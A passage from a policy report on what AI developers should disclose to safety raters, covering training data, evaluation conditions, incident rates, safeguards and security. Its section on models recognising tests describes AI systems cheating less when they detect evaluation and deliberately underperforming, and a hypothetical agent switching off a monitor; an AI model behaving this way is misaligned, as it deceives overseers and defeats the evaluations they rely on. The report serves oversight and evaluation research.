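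Fear of lawsuits is probably a stronger motive for vagueness. Shen and colleagues note that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if a full answer would expose it to a much costlier copyright claim. This doesn't justify vague answers, since one purpose of the EU summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. But lawsuits also create a problem for a safety rater, because a court might order the rater to hand over what a developer had told it in confidence. An auditor could inspect the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and take no copies. The rater could also grade legal risk separately, so that a developer that won't discuss which books it trained on can still disclose how much its training data overlaps with test data.

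Privacy is a good reason not to publish raw data or let anyone search it freely, because even a yes-or-no answer could reveal that a named patient's record was in a hospital dataset. People who want to know whether a developer used their own data need such a search, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that gives them one. A rater's needs are easier to meet, because an auditor can search for test questions and measure how well filters work while reporting only counts.

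### Rows for the disclosure schedule

Developers fill in these rows separately for pretraining and each later stage. As before, where they give no answer, they enter "not measured" or "withheld" with a reason.

| Item | What counts | Format | Recipient | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every dataset and crawl, and how the developer obtained it | Name, version and share of tokens; list of domains | Public: names and largest domains. Rater: full | Auditor compares the list with training records |
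| Licences | Data under licence, in the public domain, or used under a legal exception | Share of tokens in each group | Public: ranges. Rater: figures | Auditor traces a sample of documents to their licences |
| Dates | Collection period of each source; newest item in any stage | Month and year; exact date for the newest item | Public | Auditor checks file dates |
| Type and language | All training text, counted as often as the model trains on it | Percentages | Public: ranges. Rater: figures | Auditor recalculates a sample |
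| Personal data | Categories present, filters used and what they miss | List and miss rates | Public: categories. Rater: full | Auditor tests the filters on a sample |
| Hazardous material | Topics removed, including lawful material | Amount removed and miss rate for each topic | Rater and regulator | Auditor tests the filters on known examples |
| Synthetic data | Outputs of any model, including the developer's own | Model names, purpose and share of tokens | Public: names. Rater: full | Auditor reads the generation records |
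| Customers' data | Every product that supplies training data | Default setting, opt-out and retention period for each | Public | Auditor follows test accounts that have opted out |
| Human labelling | Work by staff, contractors and vendors | Tasks, instructions, languages, expertise and pay | Public: summary. Rater: full | Auditor reads contracts and interviews workers |
| Test overlap | Exact and near matches for every test with a published score; tests the developer funded or saw early | Search method, number of matches, and scores with and without them | Public: counts and both scores. Rater: results by question | Auditor repeats the search inside the developer's systems |
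| Rewards and penalties | Each behaviour scored, the tasks used, and whether the grader could read the reasoning | List for each training stage | Public: summary. Rater: full | Auditor reads the training code and a sample of scores |
| Training mistakes | Any reward, penalty or data that the developer did not intend | Description, share of training affected, and how the developer searched for mistakes | Public: summary. Rater: full | Auditor compares the plans with training records |

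## Disclosing evaluations so that scores can be compared

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1. The models had to pick the one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. A rater with only OpenAI's figures would have seen no progress from o1 to o3.

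Two developers can run the same test on models that have never seen its questions and still get scores that aren't comparable, because they ran it under different conditions.

### The conditions behind a score

A developer has to disclose the version of the test, the answer format and the number of questions. In the same report, OpenAI explained that it had changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. If a developer uses only some of the questions, the rater also needs to know how it chose them, because dropping the hardest ones raises the score even if the model hasn't changed.

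The model a developer tests may not be the one it releases. Developers often test a snapshot from before training ends, which may be less capable. They also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Suppose A-1 could answer 70% of a set of dangerous questions, but its safeguards make it refuse 60% of the questions at random. With safeguards on, it scores 0.4 × 70% = 28%. If developer B reports that B-1 scored 50% with its safeguards off, A-1 looks less capable than B-1 even though it is more capable.

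McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that testing a model only with its safeguards on makes it look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets around them. The score with safeguards on is closer to what an ordinary user would get, and the score with them off is closer to what someone who stole the weights would get. A rater needs both because it can't estimate one from the other. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the extra training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities.

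Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, can matter as much as the choice of model. It includes the prompts, the tools, any extra training for the test, limits on time and on how much text the model can generate, and the scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools and check its work. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with a higher limit and the best of five answers. If one developer reported the first figure and another reported the last, two identical models would appear to be about 16 percentage points apart.

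Open questions also need a grader, who may be an expert or another AI model. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. Developers should therefore name the grader and report how well it agrees with others, but a plain percentage can flatter it. If two graders each mark 10% of answers as correct, they would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of answers by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If the graders actually agree on 90% of answers, it is

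κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Human scores help readers judge what a model's score means. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. But Reed and colleagues note that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. A report that includes a human baseline therefore has to state who the people were, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's.

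### Sample size and repeated attempts

Even under identical conditions, a small test may not be able to separate two models. If A-1 solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks and B-1 solves 18, they score 30% and 45%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 percentage points. The gap of 15 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +36 points, so these totals don't show that B-1 is better. If the true rates really were 30% and 45%, each model would need to attempt about 160 tasks for the rater to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

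Results for each task can reveal more than the totals. If both models attempted the same 40 tasks, B-1 may have solved all 12 that A-1 solved and six more. If two equally good models differed on six tasks, all six differences would favor the same model only about 3% of the time. But B-1 may instead have solved 11 tasks that A-1 failed and failed 5 that A-1 solved. Equally good models that differed on 16 tasks would split them at least that unevenly about 21% of the time. The totals are 12 and 18 in both cases, so developers have a good reason to give raters the result on every task.

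Allowing repeated attempts can change a score even more than using a larger sample. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts at a task has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, by the same arithmetic that turned B-1's 20% into 89%. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone breaking into a server usually can, so the 97% is realistic. But someone with ten different answers to a difficult laboratory problem may not know which is right, and trying each one could take weeks.

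A rater can't calculate a model's score for ten attempts from its average score for one. Three models could all average 30% on a single attempt and still get different scores when allowed ten. A model with a 30% chance on every task will solve about 97% of the tasks within ten attempts. A model with a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest will solve about 50%. A model that always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the others will still score 30%. Developers should therefore report how many attempts they allowed, how they chose among the answers, and the scores for both one attempt and many.

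### What the STREAM standard requires

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard that turns most of these conditions into a checklist for tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, results, human or other baselines, and interpretation of the results.

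On most criteria, a report scores half a point for meeting a minimum standard and a full point for meeting a stricter one. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, such as the prompting strategy and tools. A full point also requires details such as the time or text limits and how the developer designed the prompts.

All the information has to be in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the original paper on the test. A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report. This rule would be sensible for a disclosure schedule too, since a rater with confidential access could also confirm those facts.

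Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 can apply to one test. For 16 of the 23, they found at least one test in the three reports whose description at least partly met the criterion. No single test's description met that many. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

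None of the reports met the other seven. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no statement of what results would have changed their conclusions. Without an example, readers can learn little from a private test such as Anthropic's 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", because they can't tell whether the questions require simple facts or difficult planning.

These findings are good evidence that leading developers reported the same kinds of test differently, but they don't show how the companies report now. All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed of the time. The grading also took judgement. Two analysts assessed most tests separately, and then all three researchers settled the disagreements. The researchers also invited each company to object.

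STREAM's main limit is that it grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a badly designed test perfectly and get full marks, so McCaslin and colleagues say nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Its first version also leaves out red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. The checklist has no item on whether the model had trained on the questions or recognised that it was being tested.

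To earn full credit under the standard, a developer must report how many test runs its published statistics are based on, but not how many it carried out in total. A developer that ran a test ten times and averaged the three lowest scores could truthfully report three runs.

### What AEF-1 requires of the evaluator

Even a complete description of a test can leave out who ran it. AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, covers the evaluator's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025 (Transluce, *Governance*). *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its main terms on independence. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including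 any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman examined METR evaluations that used the checklist and found that the word "simultaneously" in one question caused the checklist to miss important ties. METR answered "No" to that question in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR seems to have volunteered this, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. In another case, a contributor to a METR report that covered OpenAI had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention it.

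Neither case shows that the findings were biased. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could arguably cover both, but two evaluators could read that duty differently, whereas a specific question would get comparable answers. Scientific journals already ask such questions. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, and can't address an evaluator's fear that it will lose future access if its report is unfavourable. The second problem is harder to solve through disclosure. A developer can disclose which evaluators it has invited back, but a rater would struggle to tell whether the developer dropped an evaluator for poor work or for unfavourable findings.

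Readers also need to know what the developer removed from an outside evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. If an evaluator of developer B published no such table, readers couldn't tell whether B had redacted nothing or the evaluator had not mentioned the redactions.

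Other groups have proposed overlapping formats. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* called for evaluators working inside companies to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms of work. Among the 2025 proposals that McCaslin and colleagues review, Audit Cards record the context of an evaluation, such as the computing resources the evaluator had. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers tests of AI agents, including their limitations.

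Governments are also working on this. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, issued guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its Canadian counterpart has argued for sharing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding hazardous test data and methods for defeating safeguards. A rater doesn't need all these formats, but it must choose one set of definitions and apply it to every developer.

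### Results that developers leave out

A developer can describe one test run in full and still mislead readers by hiding the others. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that companies had tested several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks and compared their own models with competitors' outdated scores. Those were tests of general ability, where a high score is good publicity, but on a test of dangerous abilities a developer has an incentive to report a low score.

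Suppose B-1 has a 40% chance of solving each task in a 40-task hacking test, and B runs the test ten times. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 7.7 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations below average, or 28%. If B's safety policy required extra protection for models scoring above 35%, B could make B-1 look safely below the limit by publishing only that run. On a test of how reliably B-1 refuses dangerous requests, B could mislead readers by publishing only the highest score.

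The remedy is for developers to keep a register of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and to give the reason for excluding any. An auditor can compare the register with the developer's computing records, much as they would when checking training compute. Before testing, developers should also write down what score would change their conclusion, so that they can't move the threshold afterwards.

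A register can't include results from a test that the developer never ran. A developer that has reason to expect a bad result on a persuasion test can choose not to run one. The rater therefore has to set a list of required tests, and any that a developer skips must be marked "not measured".

Reviewers can still disagree with a developer when the results are complete. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report, along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rater that saw only the company's conclusion would not have known about that doubt.

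### Models that recognise a test

McCaslin and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning. Volkswagen's software detected official tests and cut the car's emissions while they ran. An AI model can do something similar without being programmed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well be better at this.

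Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that recognising a test can change what a model does. In their experiments on covert rule-breaking, models broke rules less often when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose A-1 recognises 80% of the scenarios in a test, cheating in 1% of those and in 10% of the others. Its test result is

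0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If B-1 never recognises a test and cheats at a constant rate of 5%, A-1 looks safer. But in real use, with no tests to recognise, A-1 would cheat twice as often as B-1. A dangerous model can also look harmless if it recognises tests of its abilities and deliberately does badly on them.

Developers can disclose how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, and report results separately for runs with and without such a mention. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be weaker evidence of safety, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing, especially if training penalised what it wrote. The scenarios that look most like tests may also differ in other ways, such as offering fewer chances to cheat.

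A stronger check is to replace obviously artificial details in the scenario with material from real use and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The developer should report both versions, and whether it trained the model on similar scenarios. These steps can't prove that a model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. A rater should therefore treat good behaviour in a test as less certain than a demonstrated ability, since a model can hide an ability but can't solve a hard task without having one.

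### Better reports, common tests or reproduction

Reporting evaluations in more detail is the easiest way to improve comparability, because developers have already run the tests and know the conditions. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers could meet many STREAM criteria in a few sentences. But if one developer tests its model on virology and another tests on chemistry, more detail will not make their scores comparable.

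A common test solves that problem, because the rater can give every model the same tasks, number of attempts and grader. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment. The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet measure dangerous abilities or safeguards. A rater could use the same design to do so.

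The rater, however, has to pay for the testing. Testing nine models on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each, would produce 18,000 answers. If an expert spent eight minutes grading each answer, the grading alone would take 2,400 hours. Automated grading would cut those hours sharply, though experts would still have to check a sample.

Developers can also game a common test. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a developer can log any that a rater sends through its ordinary service. It could also recognise the rater's account and give it a more cautious system. Testing in a closed environment, on weights whose hash matches that of the public version, would prevent both, but developers could still train on similar tasks.

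Identical conditions may not be fair, either. If A-1 works best with one format for calling tools and B-1 with another, a test that uses A's format will underestimate B-1. The rater could run each model twice, once with a standard setup and once with one that the developer tuned within a fixed budget. The standard score would show how models compare under the same conditions, and the tuned score would come closer to what each can do.

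The third option is to reproduce the developers' own tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's claims and adding an independent method. Reproduction confirms a claim and would catch a wrong score or an undisclosed condition, but the developer still chooses the test. If nine developers each had their own test, an evaluator could reproduce all nine results and still be unable to compare any two models. Comparing all nine models on every test would take 81 evaluations. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of only validating the ones a company selected.

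A test stops being useful once most models do about equally well on it. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on several biology tests levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions or answers. If 10% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score 90%. The rater will need to replace tests that have reached this point, and should run the old and new versions on the same models at least once so that it can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model.

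Raters should therefore compare models mainly on a common test. They still need developers' reports for models that outsiders can't use and for hazardous tests that a rater can't safely build. Reproducing a random sample of those results would cost much less than reproducing all of them, and would give every developer a reason to report accurately.

### Rows for the disclosure schedule

Developers fill in these rows for each required test and for any other test they cite as evidence of safety. Outside evaluators fill in the last row. Entries of "not measured" or "withheld" again need a reason.

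| Item | What counts | Format | Recipient | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Version, answer format, questions used and any changes | Name, date, number of questions and one example, redacted if hazardous | Public | Rater compares it with the original test |
| Model tested | Exact snapshot and how it differs from the released version | Date and hash | Public: date and differences. Rater: hash | Auditor recomputes the hash |
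| Safeguards | Everything that could block or change an answer | Scores with safeguards on and off; number of refusals | Public: summary. Rater: full | Auditor repeats a sample in both settings |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, scaffolding, extra training and staff time | List of methods; full prompts and settings | Public: summary. Rater: full | Auditor reruns a sample |
| Attempts and limits | Attempts at each task, how the developer chose among them, and limits on time, text and computing | Numbers, with scores for one attempt and for the maximum allowed | Public | Auditor counts attempts in the logs |
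| Grader | People or models that graded answers, and their instructions | Qualifications or model version; measure of agreement | Public: summary. Rater: full | Independent expert regrades a sample |
| Human baseline | Who took the test, and how their conditions differed | Number, expertise, recruitment, score and confidence interval | Public | Auditor reads the study records |
| Results | All tasks, including refusals and technical failures | Average, best run and 95% confidence interval; result for each task | Public: totals. Rater: results by task | Rater recalculates the totals |
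| Register of runs | Every run on this model and its earlier snapshots, including abandoned runs | Date, snapshot, settings, score and reason for any exclusion | Public: number and range of scores. Rater: full | Auditor compares it with computing records |
| Decision rule | Scores that would have changed the conclusion | Threshold and reason, dated before testing | Public, unless hazardous | Auditor checks the date |
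| Test recognition | Signs that the model treated a scenario as a test; training on similar scenarios | Share of runs, results with and without those signs, and results on more realistic versions | Public: summary. Rater: transcripts | Auditor reads a random sample of transcripts |
| Evaluator's ties and redactions | Jobs, job talks, consulting, payments and investments over the past four years, for the developer and its competitors; anything the developer removed | Answers to fixed questions; list of redacted subjects and whether they affected the findings | Public | Auditor checks contracts and compares the drafts |

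## Disclosing use, incidents, safeguards and security

Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that OpenAI had released to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A rater with only the original test results, however well documented, would not have known about the failures or OpenAI's response.

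### Why incident counts need a measure of use

Suppose developer A reports 40 serious incidents in a year and developer B reports 10. A's assistant handled 2 billion conversations in that time, while the products that B's customers built on B-1 handled 100 million. A therefore had 20 incidents per billion conversations and B had 100, five times A's rate.

Most published figures are counts, not rates. Stanford's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* (2026). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible causes for a rise like this: AI may do harm more often per use, people may use it more, or people may report more of the harm.

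They try to separate these causes for chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

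This estimate depends heavily on data from OpenAI, which had published the share of its weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) and some figures on how often its models respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that both held for every chatbot, partly because Google had released no such data for Gemini. When they simulated the uncertainty, use rose and the rate of harm fell in 59% of runs, both rose in 10%, and the rest were inconclusive. A falling rate is likely but not certain, and similar figures from Google would have greatly improved the estimate.

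Dividing by all conversations would be too crude for many comparisons. If 1% of A's conversations and 0.1% of B's are about health, A has ten times as many chances per conversation to give bad medical advice. Conversations are also a poor unit for agents, since one request can start ten hours of work. A rater therefore needs both conversation counts and agent hours, broken down by purpose. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Partnership on AI asks companies for a similar breakdown by place, sector and use, but few provide it. In the 2025 transparency index, companies averaged 25% on usage data, and Wan and colleagues found no company that gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

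### Estimating the incidents nobody noticed

A reported rate also depends on how many incidents the developer finds. To correct for this, a rater can calculate

estimated rate = reported incidents / (share detected × amount of use).

If A detects 20% of its incidents and B detects 80%, the rates per billion conversations are

A: 40 / (0.2 × 2) = 100

B: 10 / (0.8 × 0.1) = 125.

The fivefold gap has almost disappeared, and chance could easily explain what remains. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 10 is about 5 to 18, which gives B a rate between 60 and 230. If A detects only 10% of its incidents, its rate is 200 and it probably has the worse record. The share of incidents detected therefore matters as much as the count, and it is much harder to measure.

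Reading random conversations won't work. At 100 incidents per billion, reviewers would have to read 10 million conversations, on average, to find one.

A better method is to compare two independent lists. Say A's automated monitor found 25 incidents and users reported 17, with 2 on both lists, so A knows of 40 different incidents. The monitor caught 2 of the 17 that users reported, or about 12%. If the 25 it found are the same share of all incidents, there were about 212 in total, and A found roughly 19% of them. This estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A third match would have cut the estimated total to 142. The estimated total is also probably too low, because both lists tend to include the most conspicuous incidents.

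Developers can also test safeguards by replaying known failures. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only actions OpenAI judged to be of low severity. But a monitor designed after a set of failures should do well on them, so an auditor could get a fairer estimate by planting new staged incidents without warning the monitoring team.

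Developers can't rely on automated monitors alone to detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents included ordinary service faults, so the share may differ for incidents that harm users. The paper also reviews 11 developers' safety frameworks. Only six clearly describe a channel for outside reports, although the other developers may have channels that their frameworks don't mention.

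Incident counts also depend on when they are taken, because some reports arrive late. In one set of self-driving car incidents, the average delay before a report was 170 days. Such delays make recent months look safer than they were, so a rater should give every developer the same cut-off date and the same time to find late cases.

### What counts as an incident

If B-1, working as an agent inside B, switched off a monitor and an engineer noticed before any harm occurred, the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare would classify the event in different ways. It would not be an incident for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, or a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, because both definitions require actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, could include it as a near harm. California could count it as a "critical safety incident" if the model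 had used deception and the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A disclosure schedule has to use one definition of an incident, and it should record near misses separately. Aviation and other dangerous industries routinely collect near misses because these reveal hazards before anyone is hurt, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting them in AI. They are less worried that databases categorize incidents differently, since one may sort them by cause and another by harm. A rater can use both if everyone agrees on which events to include.

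The schedule must also define what counts as one incident. If A-1 gives the same wrong dose of a medicine to 500 people, A could report one fault or 500 incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, gives a coordinated attack one record regardless of the number of victims. That suits a catalogue, but a rater needs both the number of faults and the number of people affected, because one fault affecting 500 people is more serious than a single error but less worrying than 500 separate faults.

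A rater could borrow the severity scale used by the MIT AI Incident Tracker. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the tracker's ratings, which run from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. The ratings rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Developers should therefore report the number of incidents at each level rather than an average.

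Public databases can't replace developers' own records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. The undercount can be measured for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, so the database barely indicated which months had more collisions. Public databases are more useful for checking developers' records. If a well-documented incident is missing from A's records, A has missed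 it or left it out.

### What deployers know and what nobody records

B's customers run the products, so they hold much of the information about how the model is used, a problem that A mostly avoids. Kalkar and colleagues call this downstream information, as opposed to upstream information about the model itself, which B holds.

If the bank's loan adviser wrongly rejects an applicant, B may have a record of the conversation, but only the bank can tell that the applicant qualified. The bank, in turn, can't tell whether B changed the model the week before. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies in their index, lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what.

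An audit can also fail when the deployer lacks information held by the developer. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency did not provide complete data on time. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to share upstream information with whoever evaluates a deployed system. The developer and deployer would then each receive the findings about their own part, without the other's secrets.

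B could require customers to send it standard incident counts, but some won't comply. Suppose all 10 of B's incidents came from customers who send reports, and those customers account for 40% of B's conversations. B should then divide by those customers' 40 million conversations instead of all 100 million, which raises its reported rate from 100 to 250 incidents per billion conversations. A rater therefore needs to know what share of use the reports cover. For models that anyone can download, total use may be unknown.

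Some of the most useful downstream information doesn't exist. Kalkar and colleagues note that this is often true even when a developer runs its own product. The bank may not record how often loan officers overrule the adviser, and an applicant who never learns that AI was involved can't complain about it. If a rater lowered grades for "not measured" answers, developers and deployers would have a reason to start collecting this information.

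### What companies publish about impacts

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. Its researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, read more than 150 documents and assessed 19 activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The organisations include Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI.

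Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) groups the activities into four practices. Between 2025 and 2026, the leading organisations made "significant" progress on sharing usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three: supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field made the least progress on reporting incidents and violations, where its progress was "limited". These grades measure progress, not how much any one company discloses.

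The findings on specific harms are more useful to a rater. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but outsiders cannot tell how common other kinds of misuse are. Some companies voluntarily disclose security incidents but often overlook wider harm to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other safety problems. A rater using public information could therefore learn a fair amount about who uses AI and for what, but could not calculate the rate of most harms.

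### The penalty for looking hard

A developer might object that counting incidents penalises those that monitor most closely. If A detected 80% of incidents instead of 20%, it would report 160 instead of 40, though its assistant would be no more dangerous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies this bias in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, and *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in its records. Grading on raw counts would give A a good reason not to improve its monitoring.

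Correcting for the share detected removes the penalty, since 160 / 0.8 and 40 / 0.2 both give 200 incidents. But it also gives developers a reason to overstate that share. If A detected 20% but claimed 80%, its estimated rate would drop from 100 per billion to 25. The rater should therefore use an auditor's estimate of the share, not the developer's.

If even an auditor is unsure what share of its incidents a developer detects, the rater can publish a range for the developer's incident rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen with the share of incidents that go unreported. If A detects between 10% and 50% of its incidents, its true rate is between 40 and 200 per billion. If B detects between 60% and 90%, its rate is between 111 and 167. These ranges overlap, so the rater can't rank the two developers. But if it grades each developer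 on the top of its range, A can improve its grade by showing that it detects more than 10% of its incidents, which gives it a reason to look harder for them.

The rater could also penalize developers less for incidents they find and report themselves than for those outsiders find first, and not count near misses against the grade at all. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for such reports. Developers would be tempted to file real incidents as near misses to protect their grades, so an auditor would have to check a sample of the near-miss reports.

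A change of monitor also disrupts comparisons over time. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant bias largely cancels out in year-to-year comparisons, but a better monitor changes the bias. A could run its old and new monitors side by side for a few months to show how much of the rise comes from the new monitor.

### Safeguards and internal use

Counts of safeguard actions, such as account bans, are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its next update. The fall could mean that fewer people broke the rules, that Anthropic caught fewer of them, or that it changed its enforcement. The appeals data are slightly more informative. In the earlier period, 36,000 users appealed and Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans, about 4% of those appealed, though users banned by mistake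 may have left without appealing.

Counts of blocked requests have the same weakness. If a filter stops 90% of 10,000 dangerous requests and wrongly stops 1% of 100 million harmless ones, it blocks 1,009,000 requests, of which fewer than 1% are dangerous. The developer could truthfully advertise a million blocked requests even though 1,000 dangerous ones got through. The rater needs both error rates, how long any safeguard was out of service, and how quickly the developer fixed known ways around it. Only three of the 13 companies in the transparency index (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed evaluations of how well their safeguards work.

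Developers should report internal use separately, because staff may give agents access to source code, servers and unreleased models that customers cannot reach. Besides the list of internal models, the rater needs to know how many hours agents work, what they can do without approval, how much of their work anyone reviews, and how often staff or monitors stop them. This record should include OpenAI's pause in access, with its dates and the reason.

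### Security facts and the power to stop a release

Developers have good reason to keep some security details secret, but less reason than they sometimes suggest. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included securing model weights, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. Since then, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index have disclosed how they protect their weights. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing this much reduces security little, if at all. They note that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the index's point for this.

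A developer can decide what to publish by asking whether the fact would help a thief choose a target or a method. It can safely publish that an outside team attacked its defences in March, and that it fixed every serious flaw within 30 days. It can also say roughly how many people are able to copy a full set of weights. Those people's names, any unfixed flaw, and the amount of outgoing data that triggers an alarm should go only to an auditor, who can give the rater a grade for each control.

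A clean record is weak evidence of good security, because a company with poor logs might not notice a theft. A practical test is more informative. An outside team could try to copy a dummy file stored like the real weights. The developer could then publish whether the team succeeded and how long the defenders took to notice, without revealing how the team attempted it.

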